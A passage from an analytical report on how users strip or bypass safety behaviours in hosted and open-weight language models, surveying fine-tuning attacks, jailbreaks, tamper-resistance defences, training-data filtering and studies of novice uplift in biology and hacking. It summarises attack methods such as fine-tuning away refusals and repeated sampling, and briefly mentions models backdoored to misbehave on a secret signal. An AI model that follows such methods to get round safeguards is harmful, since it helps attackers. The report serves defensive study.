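where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the results. The score is g · ∇S, so a high score means that training on the example makes the model less safe. In a toy model with two weights, suppose that S rises by 3 for each unit added to the first weight and by 1 for each unit added to the second. An example that shifts the weights by −0.2 and +0.1 changes S by 3 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.1, which is −0.5. The example is harmful to the model, however innocent its text.

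Hu and colleagues measure S by how much more likely the model is to begin its answer to a harmful request with the first word of a typical refusal than with the first word of a typical agreement. One such request is enough to score a whole dataset. This probably works because refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, as Qi and colleagues found, so damage to the refusals appears there first.

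In the main test, Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary data mixed with openly harmful examples. Without a defence, the tuned model answered 98 per cent of harmful requests. OpenAI's content filter reduced this to 75 per cent, Llama Guard to 7 per cent and GradShield to 1 per cent, and the model learned its intended task equally well. When the harmful examples did not look harmful, the rate was 75 per cent without a defence, 53 per cent with Llama Guard, 29 per cent with OpenAI's filter and again 1 per cent with GradShield. GradShield was less effective when nine tenths of the data was harmful, and the model still answered 25 per cent of harmful requests after two rounds of removal.

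Scoring the examples takes about as much computing as one pass of training, or a quarter of a typical four-pass job, and the company then has to train the model again. Honest customers whose copies pass the first test require almost no extra computing.

GradShield depends entirely on its safety test, which Hu and colleagues assume is accurate. They leave out of their analysis customers who train a model to behave well until it receives a secret signal. An auditing agent might catch some of those customers. But the Canadian results suggest that the test can also be wrong about customers who mean no harm. A customer who wants a model for marking multiple-choice exams could fail the first step because the judge wrongly classes single letters as harmful, and GradShield would then remove good examples unnecessarily. Checking whether the answers make sense, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend,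 would reduce that risk.

### What this access does to the first premise

Users could fairly reliably remove refusals from the models that companies let customers fine-tune between 2023 and 2025. It is less clear whether they could also defeat the safeguards around those models, because studies of tuned models mostly measure what the model will write rather than what a customer could get past the developer's filters and account checks.

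Developers can do a great deal to stop users removing safety behaviours through a fine-tuning service, including declining to offer one, so the premise that users can do this whatever the developer does is wrong here. The public apparently cannot fine-tune the strongest hosted models of late 2026, so anyone who wants to defeat their safeguards has to use prompts. This protection depends on a business decision that companies could reverse. Google's customers were asking to tune newer models within months of their release, and a company that agrees would need better defences than the ones researchers got past in 2025.

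Even when customers mean no harm, testing the original model can't establish how safe a tuned copy is, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Whether the copy is safer or less safe than the original depends on the model, the training data and partly on chance, as the two Llama copies with different random seeds show. A hospital that buys a medical model built on a well-tested original could be getting a model like UltraMedical or one like Meditron3. Both *SafeTune* and *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* therefore recommend testing each tuned version separately, and Khan and colleagues add that the tests should match the setting in which people will use it. The developer of a hosted model is well placed to run these tests because it holds the original, the copy and the training data.

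## Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can make altered copies that the developer will never see or test. The developer also gives up the filters, account bans and repairs that protect a hosted model. If users can remove safety behaviours whatever a developer does, the evidence should be clearest for open-weight models.

### What changes when users hold the weights

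Users of an open-weight model can switch off any filter that comes with the weights, and the developer's fixes no longer reach every user. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

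Nobody monitors what people do with a downloaded model, and someone who runs it at home has no account to lose. The risk d of losing the account is therefore zero in the earlier formula for an attacker's chance of ever succeeding, S = p/(p + d − pd). If every try has the same chance of success, S is 100 per cent for any break rate p above zero, compared with about 23 per cent in the example of a hosted model. Removing the model's refusals is usually quicker than repeatedly trying to get past them.

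A developer can at least delay releasing the weights, which is irreversible. Casper and colleagues describe staged release, in which a limited group uses the model before anyone can download it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did something similar in October 2026. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company announced a new model, available immediately in its apps and API, and promised the weights by November 4, less than two weeks later. That is long enough to find an obvious fault but leaves little time for thorough outside testing.

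### Tampering with 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study by a University of Waterloo team, succeeded in modifying all 21 of the open-weight models it tested, as part of a much larger experiment. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Some were base models and some were finished assistants. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct to which other researchers had added defences against tampering.

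The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Two simulate a business fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes, and six fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. The last alters the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights.

Fine-tuning can fail because of poor settings, so Hossain and colleagues used a search program to run 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, or 7,560 in all. For each pairing, they reported the most harmful result among the trials in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10 per cent of its original value. A model that started at 45 per cent, for example, had to score at least 40.5 per cent after tampering.

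This condition excludes copies that are too damaged to be useful. When the team dropped the condition and looked only for harmfulness, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3 8B's exam score from 59 to 18 per cent.

Harmfulness is a score from 0 to 1. A grading program rates each answer to a set of harmful requests on whether the model complied, how specific the answer is and how convincing it is. A refusal scores 0. An average of 0.74 could mean that the model gave answers scoring 1 to 74 requests in 100 and refused the rest, or that it answered all of them a little vaguely, so the average is not the percentage of answers that were dangerous. Russinovich criticises the benchmark because a convincing answer can also be wrong. The benchmark measures whether safety survives tampering and does not check whether the answers are true.

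For all 21 models, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74 without exceeding the limit on lost ability. The worst scores for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights were between 0.86 and 0.90. Tampering accounts for only part of these scores, since Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering.

The choice among the six kinds of deliberate fine-tuning made little difference. Their average scores across the models ranged from 0.76 to 0.84, so even the least effective worked well. Interfering with internal activity had a milder effect on the larger models. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, as in the studies of accidental loss.

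The MMLU-Pro exam is a rough check on whether a modified model has kept its abilities. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10 per cent, scores for following instructions, conversation, maths and programming did too in 79 to 89 per cent of cases. A drop that large is therefore a good warning sign, but a model that keeps its score could still have lost a particular skill.

The main tests also used small models. In a shorter search with one kind of fine-tuning, Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, against 0.81 for the 8-billion-weight version, and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the smaller Llama model. Within that range, larger models were no better protected. But Moonshot AI puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-weight class, about 40 times the size of the largest model in the study, and fine-tuning a model that big takes far more equipment.

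FAR.AI has tested the trained refusals of two current-generation models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that China's DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but answered 98 to 100 per cent of them under attacks that needed little skill and between 15 and 150 minutes of work. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Kimi complied with 0.3 per cent of direct requests and with up to 99.4 per cent under attack.

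A company that tried either model with plain harmful requests would have thought its refusals excellent.

### Altered copies in circulation

Thousands of models stripped of their safety behaviours are in circulation, and hundreds of them are versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to Transformer. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have found copies trained specifically for malicious tasks. Altered image generators are already the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

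The number of unrestricted copies of a model is a poor guide to the number of criminals using them. People may want an unrestricted model for violent fiction, for research or because refusals annoy them, and no operator has records that distinguish these users from dangerous ones. Researchers can sometimes work out from the weights alone which model a copy descends from. This could help investigators after an incident or show a developer how far its release has spread, but it does not stop anyone from running the copy.

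Altered copies are nearly certain to appear, so a developer can make one itself before release and test how dangerous it is. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. It delayed the release in July 2025 for more testing, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that the altered version was no more dangerous than models already available. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

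### Training that anticipates tampering

Ordinary safety training makes a model behave well as it stands. Some researchers try to make it behave well after an attack, by simulating the attack during training. Let θ stand for the model's weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. In simplified form, training then looks for weights that give a low value of

E(θ) + λH(A(θ))

where E is the model's error on ordinary tasks, H is its harmfulness, and λ sets how much the developer cares about one compared with the other. As the weights change, the program attacks them again and adjusts them again. If this works, the first steps of a real attack lead nowhere useful.

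Methods that train a model to resist tampering cover only the attacks the developer thought to simulate. Casper and colleagues note that each of these methods has trained against a narrow class of tampering, and that a model can resist one class and still be easily defeated by another.

The defence can also damage the model. TAR, a well-known method of this type, reduced the worst harmfulness score for Llama 3 8B Instruct in TamperBench from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18 per cent on the exam, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model, so few people would choose to use it. About 8 of the 27 lost points came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

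Another group of defences changes how a model processes harmful material internally. Circuit breaking trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual pattern of activity. A later variant called CRL gave some protection against harmless fine-tuning, after which the model's average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 without the defence. After deliberately harmful fine-tuning, the average was 0.85 with or without it. CRL could still be useful to a firm that wants to customise a model without accidentally weakening its safety behaviours.

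Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' exam scores from 38–46 per cent to 7–9 per cent, yet average harmfulness after deliberate tampering was at least 0.70.

These results are hard to reconcile with the papers that introduce such defences, which often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. Casper and colleagues find that when outside researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps, and most safety training fails within dozens.

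TamperBench suggests that one reason for the gap is that researchers can honestly report success when they test a defence only against a weak attack. Researchers had designed several of the defences for a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them against a short attack that used mostly harmless data. One of these, Booster, reduced Qwen3 8B's score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82.

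Step counts are also a poor measure of how much computing the training takes. One step on a model with 100 billion weights takes roughly as much computing as a hundred steps on a model with one billion, if each step uses the same amount of text. A claim that a model resists 10,000 steps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model's size and how much text each step uses.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

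All these defences are meant to block access to something the model has already learned. A developer could instead remove the dangerous material from the training text, so that users would have much less to recover.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, built a two-stage filter to remove dangerous biology from a model's training data. First, a word search passes any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious ones, such as "pathogen". About 92 per cent of the documents in the main training collection pass at this stage. A small classifier then assesses the meaning of the remaining documents and rejects those it rates as too close to the dangerous subject. The filter adds less than 1 per cent to the computing needed to train the model.

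The team also tried a stricter filter that removes every document the word search flags, which was 8.4 per cent of the main collection. This filter removes many harmless documents but misses fewer harmful ones.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but closely related to what someone making a biological weapon would need. The filtered models did badly on these questions but no worse on unrelated subjects. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The best safeguards added after training lasted less than a tenth as long.

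Someone who fine-tunes a refusal-trained model mostly needs to stop it from refusing. If a subject was instead filtered out of the model's training data, they have to teach it that subject, which takes a lot of suitable text and a way to test whether the model has learned it.

A quicker alternative, though, is to supply the relevant information in the prompt, as a search tool might. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use this information to answer. Circuit breaking helped against this as long as nobody altered the model, but no combination of defences they tested held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

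How much this matters depends on the user. An expert who already has the right papers would get a competent assistant. A novice would have to know which papers to find, or rely on the model to search for them. Human experts search their own subject better than outsiders do. Casper and colleagues think models may also search better in subjects they know, but they are not aware of any direct test on large models.

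Later evidence on filtering is mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The paper calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. But Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss. They suggest that filtering works for whole fields of science, but poorly for narrow specialities or general habits such as abusive language.

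Filtering also relies on guesses about which documents will teach a model the unwanted subject, and the remaining text can still teach some of it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, therefore added a second measure. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

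To test the result, they measured how much medical research text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the amounts in thousands of tokens. Filtering single words hides individual medical words instead of removing whole documents. Unlearning is an attempt, after training, to erase what a filtered model still knows. Suppression is the backward step that Glarou and Jaggi added during training.

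| Weights in the model | Filtering documents | Filtering single words | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 160 | 170 | 390 |
| 224 million | 120 | 180 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 180 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1,030 million | 100 | 230 | 150 | 2,090 |

In the largest model, suppression during training made relearning about 20 times as hard as document filtering alone did, and this advantage grew with model size. General performance hardly changed, although the model became somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject.

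Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, or some 20 billion tokens for the largest. Undoing the suppression took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of that. However, models learn to predict medical prose more easily than they learn medicine. Even after eight times as much fine-tuning, the suppressed model was still worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

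### A filtered model on the market

Moonshot tried filtering training data for a product, Kimi K3.1 Pro. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and traced this to security material in the training text and practice tasks. According to the news article *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed this material because it did not want an open-weight release to push hacking ability beyond what already existed.

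*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's internal test, which asks for working attacks on recently disclosed flaws. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, while the released model, trained without it, solved 81.0 per cent. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, but an attacker would still get a working attack about four times in five.

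This effect is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found in biology, probably for two reasons. The first is that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so the model kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training. UK and US government testers had found that K3's own safeguards allowed help with developing attacks, according to an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency. The second reason is that attacking software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills.

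Independent testing supports this. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that the two models did about equally well at attacking three new simulated networks that the UK institute had built. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Mythos 5 dates from June, so Kimi may well have met Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier, but the filtering did not keep a powerful hacking tool from the public.

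### Making altered copies unreliable

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich assumes that someone will remove a model's refusals and tries to make the resulting copy useless. Training simulates this removal and teaches the altered model to give fluent answers that contain a critical mistake. In its normal state, the model learns to keep refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones correctly.

In a controlled experiment, Russinovich trained Qwen3 14B to produce a harmless marker in reply to certain prompts. The experiment showed that training could make this behaviour appear almost only after the model's safety behaviours were removed. When the training simulated this removal, the marker appeared in 0.55 per cent of the intact model's answers and in 99.98 per cent after a real removal. After ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31 per cent of answers before removal and 0.14 per cent after.

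The full defence covered eight models with 9 to 122 billion weights. Russinovich removed the refusal behaviour from a defended and an undefended version of each, asked both for help with dangerous chemistry and biology, and had another AI model check the answers for fatal flaws. A flaw counted as fatal if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. For seven of the models, 51 to 90 per cent of the defended version's answers had such a flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the undefended version. The defence failed on the smallest model, where only 20 per cent of the defended version's answers were fatally flawed.

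Further training did not easily stop the defended model from giving false answers. An attacker who does not know the right answers can reward a copy only for being helpful and detailed, and the false answers were already both. After this kind of training, more than half of the answers from the defended Qwen3 14B still had fatal flaws, compared with 8 per cent or less from an undefended copy.

Asking the same question many times worked better for the attacker than asking once, because correct details can recur while the errors vary. Russinovich tested only 24 requests per model and collected 64 answers to each. Russinovich could reconstruct a fully usable procedure from those answers for 2 requests with Qwen3 14B (8.3 per cent) and 15 with Qwen3.5 27B (62.5 per cent).

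The defence has narrower uses than a filter. It does not stop jailbreaks, because the intact model still gives correct answers when a prompt gets past its refusals. It also doesn't help if a version of the same model without the defence is already public. Someone with an independent source of correct information could correct the false answers, and Russinovich excludes such attackers from the claim.

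A procedure that fails could still injure the person who tries it or people nearby. A government tester who removed such a model's safety behaviours to find out how dangerous it was might seriously underestimate the danger, unless the developer also supplied an undefended copy.

### What "tamper-resistant" should mean

Researchers have called models "tamper-resistant" whether their safeguards withstand dozens of training steps or thousands. The protein study gives a sensible general definition, that removing the safeguard must take a lot of resources, but does not specify what amount to compare this with.

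The best comparison is with teaching the dangerous ability anew. Let C₁ be the lowest cost at which anyone has removed a safeguard while leaving the model's abilities largely intact. Let C₂ be the cost of teaching the same ability to a similar model that never had it. Then

R = C₁/C₂

is the share of the work that the safeguard forces an attacker to repeat. If R is close to zero, the ability is still in the model and the safeguard only hides it. If R is close to 1, the attacker gains almost nothing from what the model learned before. The label should require R to be a sizeable share, perhaps a half.

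By this standard, trained refusals are not tamper-resistant. If a good defence lasts for 300 steps, and a filtered model of the same size needs at least 10,000 similar steps to learn the missing subject, R is at most 0.03. For a thoroughly filtered model, R is about 1 almost by definition, since undoing the filter means teaching the subject. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression gives an R of about 20 for predicting medical text, because their model was harder to teach than one that had never been trained on the subject. For hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro, R would be low, since the model retains most of the ability.

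R does not measure whether an attacker can afford the work, so a developer should publish the price as well. O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens were about 0.05 per cent of the number they used to train the model. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but a well-funded group could probably still afford it. Finding enough accurate text may be harder than paying for the computing, though nobody has established how much of an obstacle that is.

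People other than the inventor should measure both figures. They should try many kinds of tampering with many settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, because C₁ is only the cost of the cheapest method found so far and a better attack can suddenly lower it. The developer of a hosted model could respond to such an attack, but with an open-weight model, R falls for every copy already downloaded.

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that developers can at most hope to make this onerous. No published defence has made refusals onerous to remove without ruining the model, so users can remove them from the open-weight models released so far without onerous work. If a developer has kept a whole subject out of the training text, the user has nothing to remove and must instead supply the missing ability.

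## What a model can do once its refusals are gone

The second premise is that a model keeps its dangerous abilities when users remove or bypass its refusals. Refusals affect only which requests a model complies with. Removing them adds no knowledge or skill, so the model's existing abilities still limit what users can make it do.

A model that doesn't refuse to help with hacking may still lack the skill to do it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on puzzles from hacking competitions and on breaking into simulated computer networks (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The model never refused, so removing its refusals would not have helped an attacker. In the simulated networks, it failed every time unless the testers gave it hints. It often wasted time on slow commands, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

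That was in August 2025, and by December 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro could attack newer simulated networks about as well as Mythos 5. A model's limited ability protects people only temporarily, so testers have to measure ability again with each new model.

### How much ability a jailbreak costs

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) set out to measure by how much. Because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are any good, the team made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions with known answers. They did this with three Llama 3.1 models through instructions or fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, which triggered the model's own safety training. They also wrote a version about unicorns and magic potions to check that the odd subject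 matter was not itself causing errors.

They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and calculated

(A₀ − A₁)/A₀

where A₀ is the original model's accuracy and A₁ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. Leaving out the questions it still refuses keeps this "tax" separate from how often the jailbreak works.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94 per cent of a set of school maths problems. When it was jailbroken with one class of attack, in which a second AI model keeps rewriting the request, it solved only about 8 per cent, losing 91 per cent of its original accuracy. The largest such loss in any test was 92 per cent. Some jailbreaks got Claude to answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent.

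Other methods reduced accuracy very little. Fine-tuning largely restored the Llama model's original accuracy, and so did one class of prompt attack, although that attack got past the refusals on the biology questions less than a fifth of the time. The model therefore still had the ability to answer, and particular jailbreaks caused the loss of accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy, so a high success rate is poor evidence that an attacker gets good answers. Larger models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

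These results may be compatible with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that its jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. The institute times how long its experts take to find a jailbreak that accurate. A typical jailbreak may reduce accuracy a lot, even if the best ones reduce it very little. Skilled attackers can also keep looking for a better jailbreak, provided that they can tell good answers from bad.

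### A gap that grows with size

People who hold the weights can usually avoid the tax. TamperBench, for instance, counted only altered copies that kept at least 90 per cent of their exam score, and still found a successful attack on every model. Dombrowski and colleagues measured what such copies could do, using a quantity they call the safety gap. They first estimated each model's effective dangerous capability as

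E = a × c

where a is the share of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related science that it gets right, and c is the share of openly dangerous requests that it complies with. The safety gap is E for the stripped copy minus E for the model as released. Multiplying makes sense because a model that knows everything but refuses is little help to an attacker, and so is one that agrees to everything but knows nothing.

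The tests covered five Llama 3 models with between 1 and 405 billion weights. Accuracy in biology rose from about 55 per cent in the smallest model to about 85 per cent in the largest, and removing the refusals hardly changed it. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests, while the copies without refusals complied with up to 95 per cent. If we assume rates of 5 and 95 per cent for every model and multiply each by accuracy, the difference between the released model and its copy is about 0.5 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest.

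Ability probably rises more steeply with model size than the score does, because the questions had four options and a model that guesses gets a quarter of them right. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, the share it knows is (a − 0.25)/0.75. That share doubles from 40 per cent for the smallest model to 80 per cent for the largest, while the score rises by about half. Tests of only the released models would not show this growth, because E stayed below 0.05 for nearly all of them, whatever their size.

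After models were fine-tuned to remove their refusals, a judging model rated their answers to trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Suppressing the internal direction that controls refusal had almost no effect on quality.

The safety gap is a rough measure. The multiple-choice questions are themselves harmless, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that E will be too high if models are worse at dangerous ones. They found the same pattern in a second model family, Qwen 2.5, but tested no others. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* adds that its small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do. Even so, the second premise holds up well for open-weight models with ordinary refusal training. A competent attacker can remove the refusals and keep most of the model's knowledge, which increases with model size.

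### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues altered a copy to find out what an attacker could get it to do. They assumed the attacker had technical experts, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, and it still answered general science questions almost as well as before. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking by training it further and giving it tools such as a web browser. They compared it with OpenAI's o3, the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, and, where possible, human experts.

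In biology, the altered model did much better than the released one. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer any of them, while the altered model scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Most of the overall gain came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, and the rest came from greater ability. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. In outside tests run with SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

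The extra training in hacking made little difference, and every version scored below o3. Repeated attempts would help, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level puzzles. A well-funded group could afford that many tries when searching published code for flaws, but on a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably expose the attacker.

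OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked before release whether an attacker could raise the model to what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even thorough fine-tuning had not done so. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well.

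The results may understate what a determined attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialist training material, used simple tools, and did not try putting back the dangerous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. They also did not give rival open-weight models the same treatment, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which errs on the side of caution for the second question but does not affect the first.

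As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no similar test by another leading open-weight developer. Moonshot later ran a partly similar test, comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained on security material. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much hacking ability an attacker might restore by adding that material back through training.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI's second question is about marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open-weight models create beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. To estimate it, a researcher has to name the threat and the likely attacker, then describe the risk and the defences that would exist without the model. Only then can they work out how much risk the model adds and how easily defenders could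 adapt, and they should state their assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies the paper checked had left out part of this analysis.

A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that 30 in 100 would-be attackers could get past some obstacle with a search engine, 40 with the best open-weight model already available, and 42 with a new one. The new model's marginal risk is 12 in 100 compared with the search engine but only 2 in 100 compared with the older model. If ten releases in a row each add 2, the total reaches 60, although no single release looked important. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual increase and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Their warning applies equally to Moonshot, which aimed to keep Kimi's hacking ability within what already existed.

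The baseline should also include hosted models. If an attacker can easily find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, an open-weight model of similar ability with its refusals removed adds less danger than it would if every hosted model were as well defended as Fable 5. One company's weak safeguards can therefore make another company's release look acceptable.

Estimates of marginal risk also go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automatically finding software flaws to be low, partly because they knew of no criminals who had done this successfully with open-weight models. The strongest open-weight model at the time was far less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

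### What novices can do with the answers

High test scores do not establish that a person can use a model to cause harm. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* reports an early trial that found gains too small to be statistically significant. OpenAI also pointed out that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

The UK AI Security Institute later found a much larger effect on planning. It asked people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

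Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times the chance. The institute's report gives the ratio without the underlying success rates. If 5 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's success rate would be about 20 per cent. If 20 per cent had succeeded, it would be about 54 per cent. A protocol counted as feasible if no essential part was missing. The novices only had to write the protocols, and laboratory staff carried out some of them to confirm the scoring.

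*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit in other work done at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when a novice used them, so the participants were not using the models' full ability.

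Laboratory results are much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use leading models with the safety classifiers switched off, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing the second premise on people, because the models had fewer safeguards than their public versions.

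AI may still have helped people in the trial. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

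Many researchers blame such failures on a lack of practical skill, which a chatbot cannot easily teach. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that the main barrier for untrained people is often skill rather than knowledge. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that the models in Hong's trial had often given bad advice, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people in the AI group chose the right materials for one task and that 12 of them succeeded. According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, about twice what the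 original figures imply.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They think the benefit could now be larger, though only a new trial can confirm this. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also argue against relying on users' inexperience for protection, because the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

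Attackers could also be experts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that do some biological design work themselves instead of explaining how to do it. An expert can use them to test many more designs than before. Hong's results are weak evidence about experts, who already have the practical skills that the novices in the study lacked.

### Documented misuse

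The best-documented harm from open-weight models involves sexual images rather than weapons. Kapoor and colleagues report that by early 2024 people had used open image generators to make vast numbers of sexualised pictures of others without their consent, and that several incidents had caused clear harm. A bot on the messaging service Telegram had already made more than 100,000 such pictures with older techniques. But users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and people with no expertise can then use it. Kapoor and colleagues judge the marginal risk to be considerable. In these cases, users could easily get round any guardrails on the models, which already had all the ability the task required.

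People can sometimes misuse text models without defeating a safeguard. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI's threat reports from 2024 and February 2025 on people using existing models to write phishing messages, which trick recipients into giving away passwords or money, and code that exploits software flaws. A phishing message can look like ordinary business correspondence, so a model may not refuse to write one. Hacking requests can also pass as legitimate security work, and in OpenAI's hacking tests o3 refused only 0.7 per cent of the time with its normal safeguards.

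In Zhang and colleagues' biology study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, even though the models had safeguards. The participants were research volunteers answering test questions, so their experience is not evidence of misuse. It does suggest that a malicious user could get a good deal of help without removing any safety behaviour, and making refusals harder to remove would not stop such a user.

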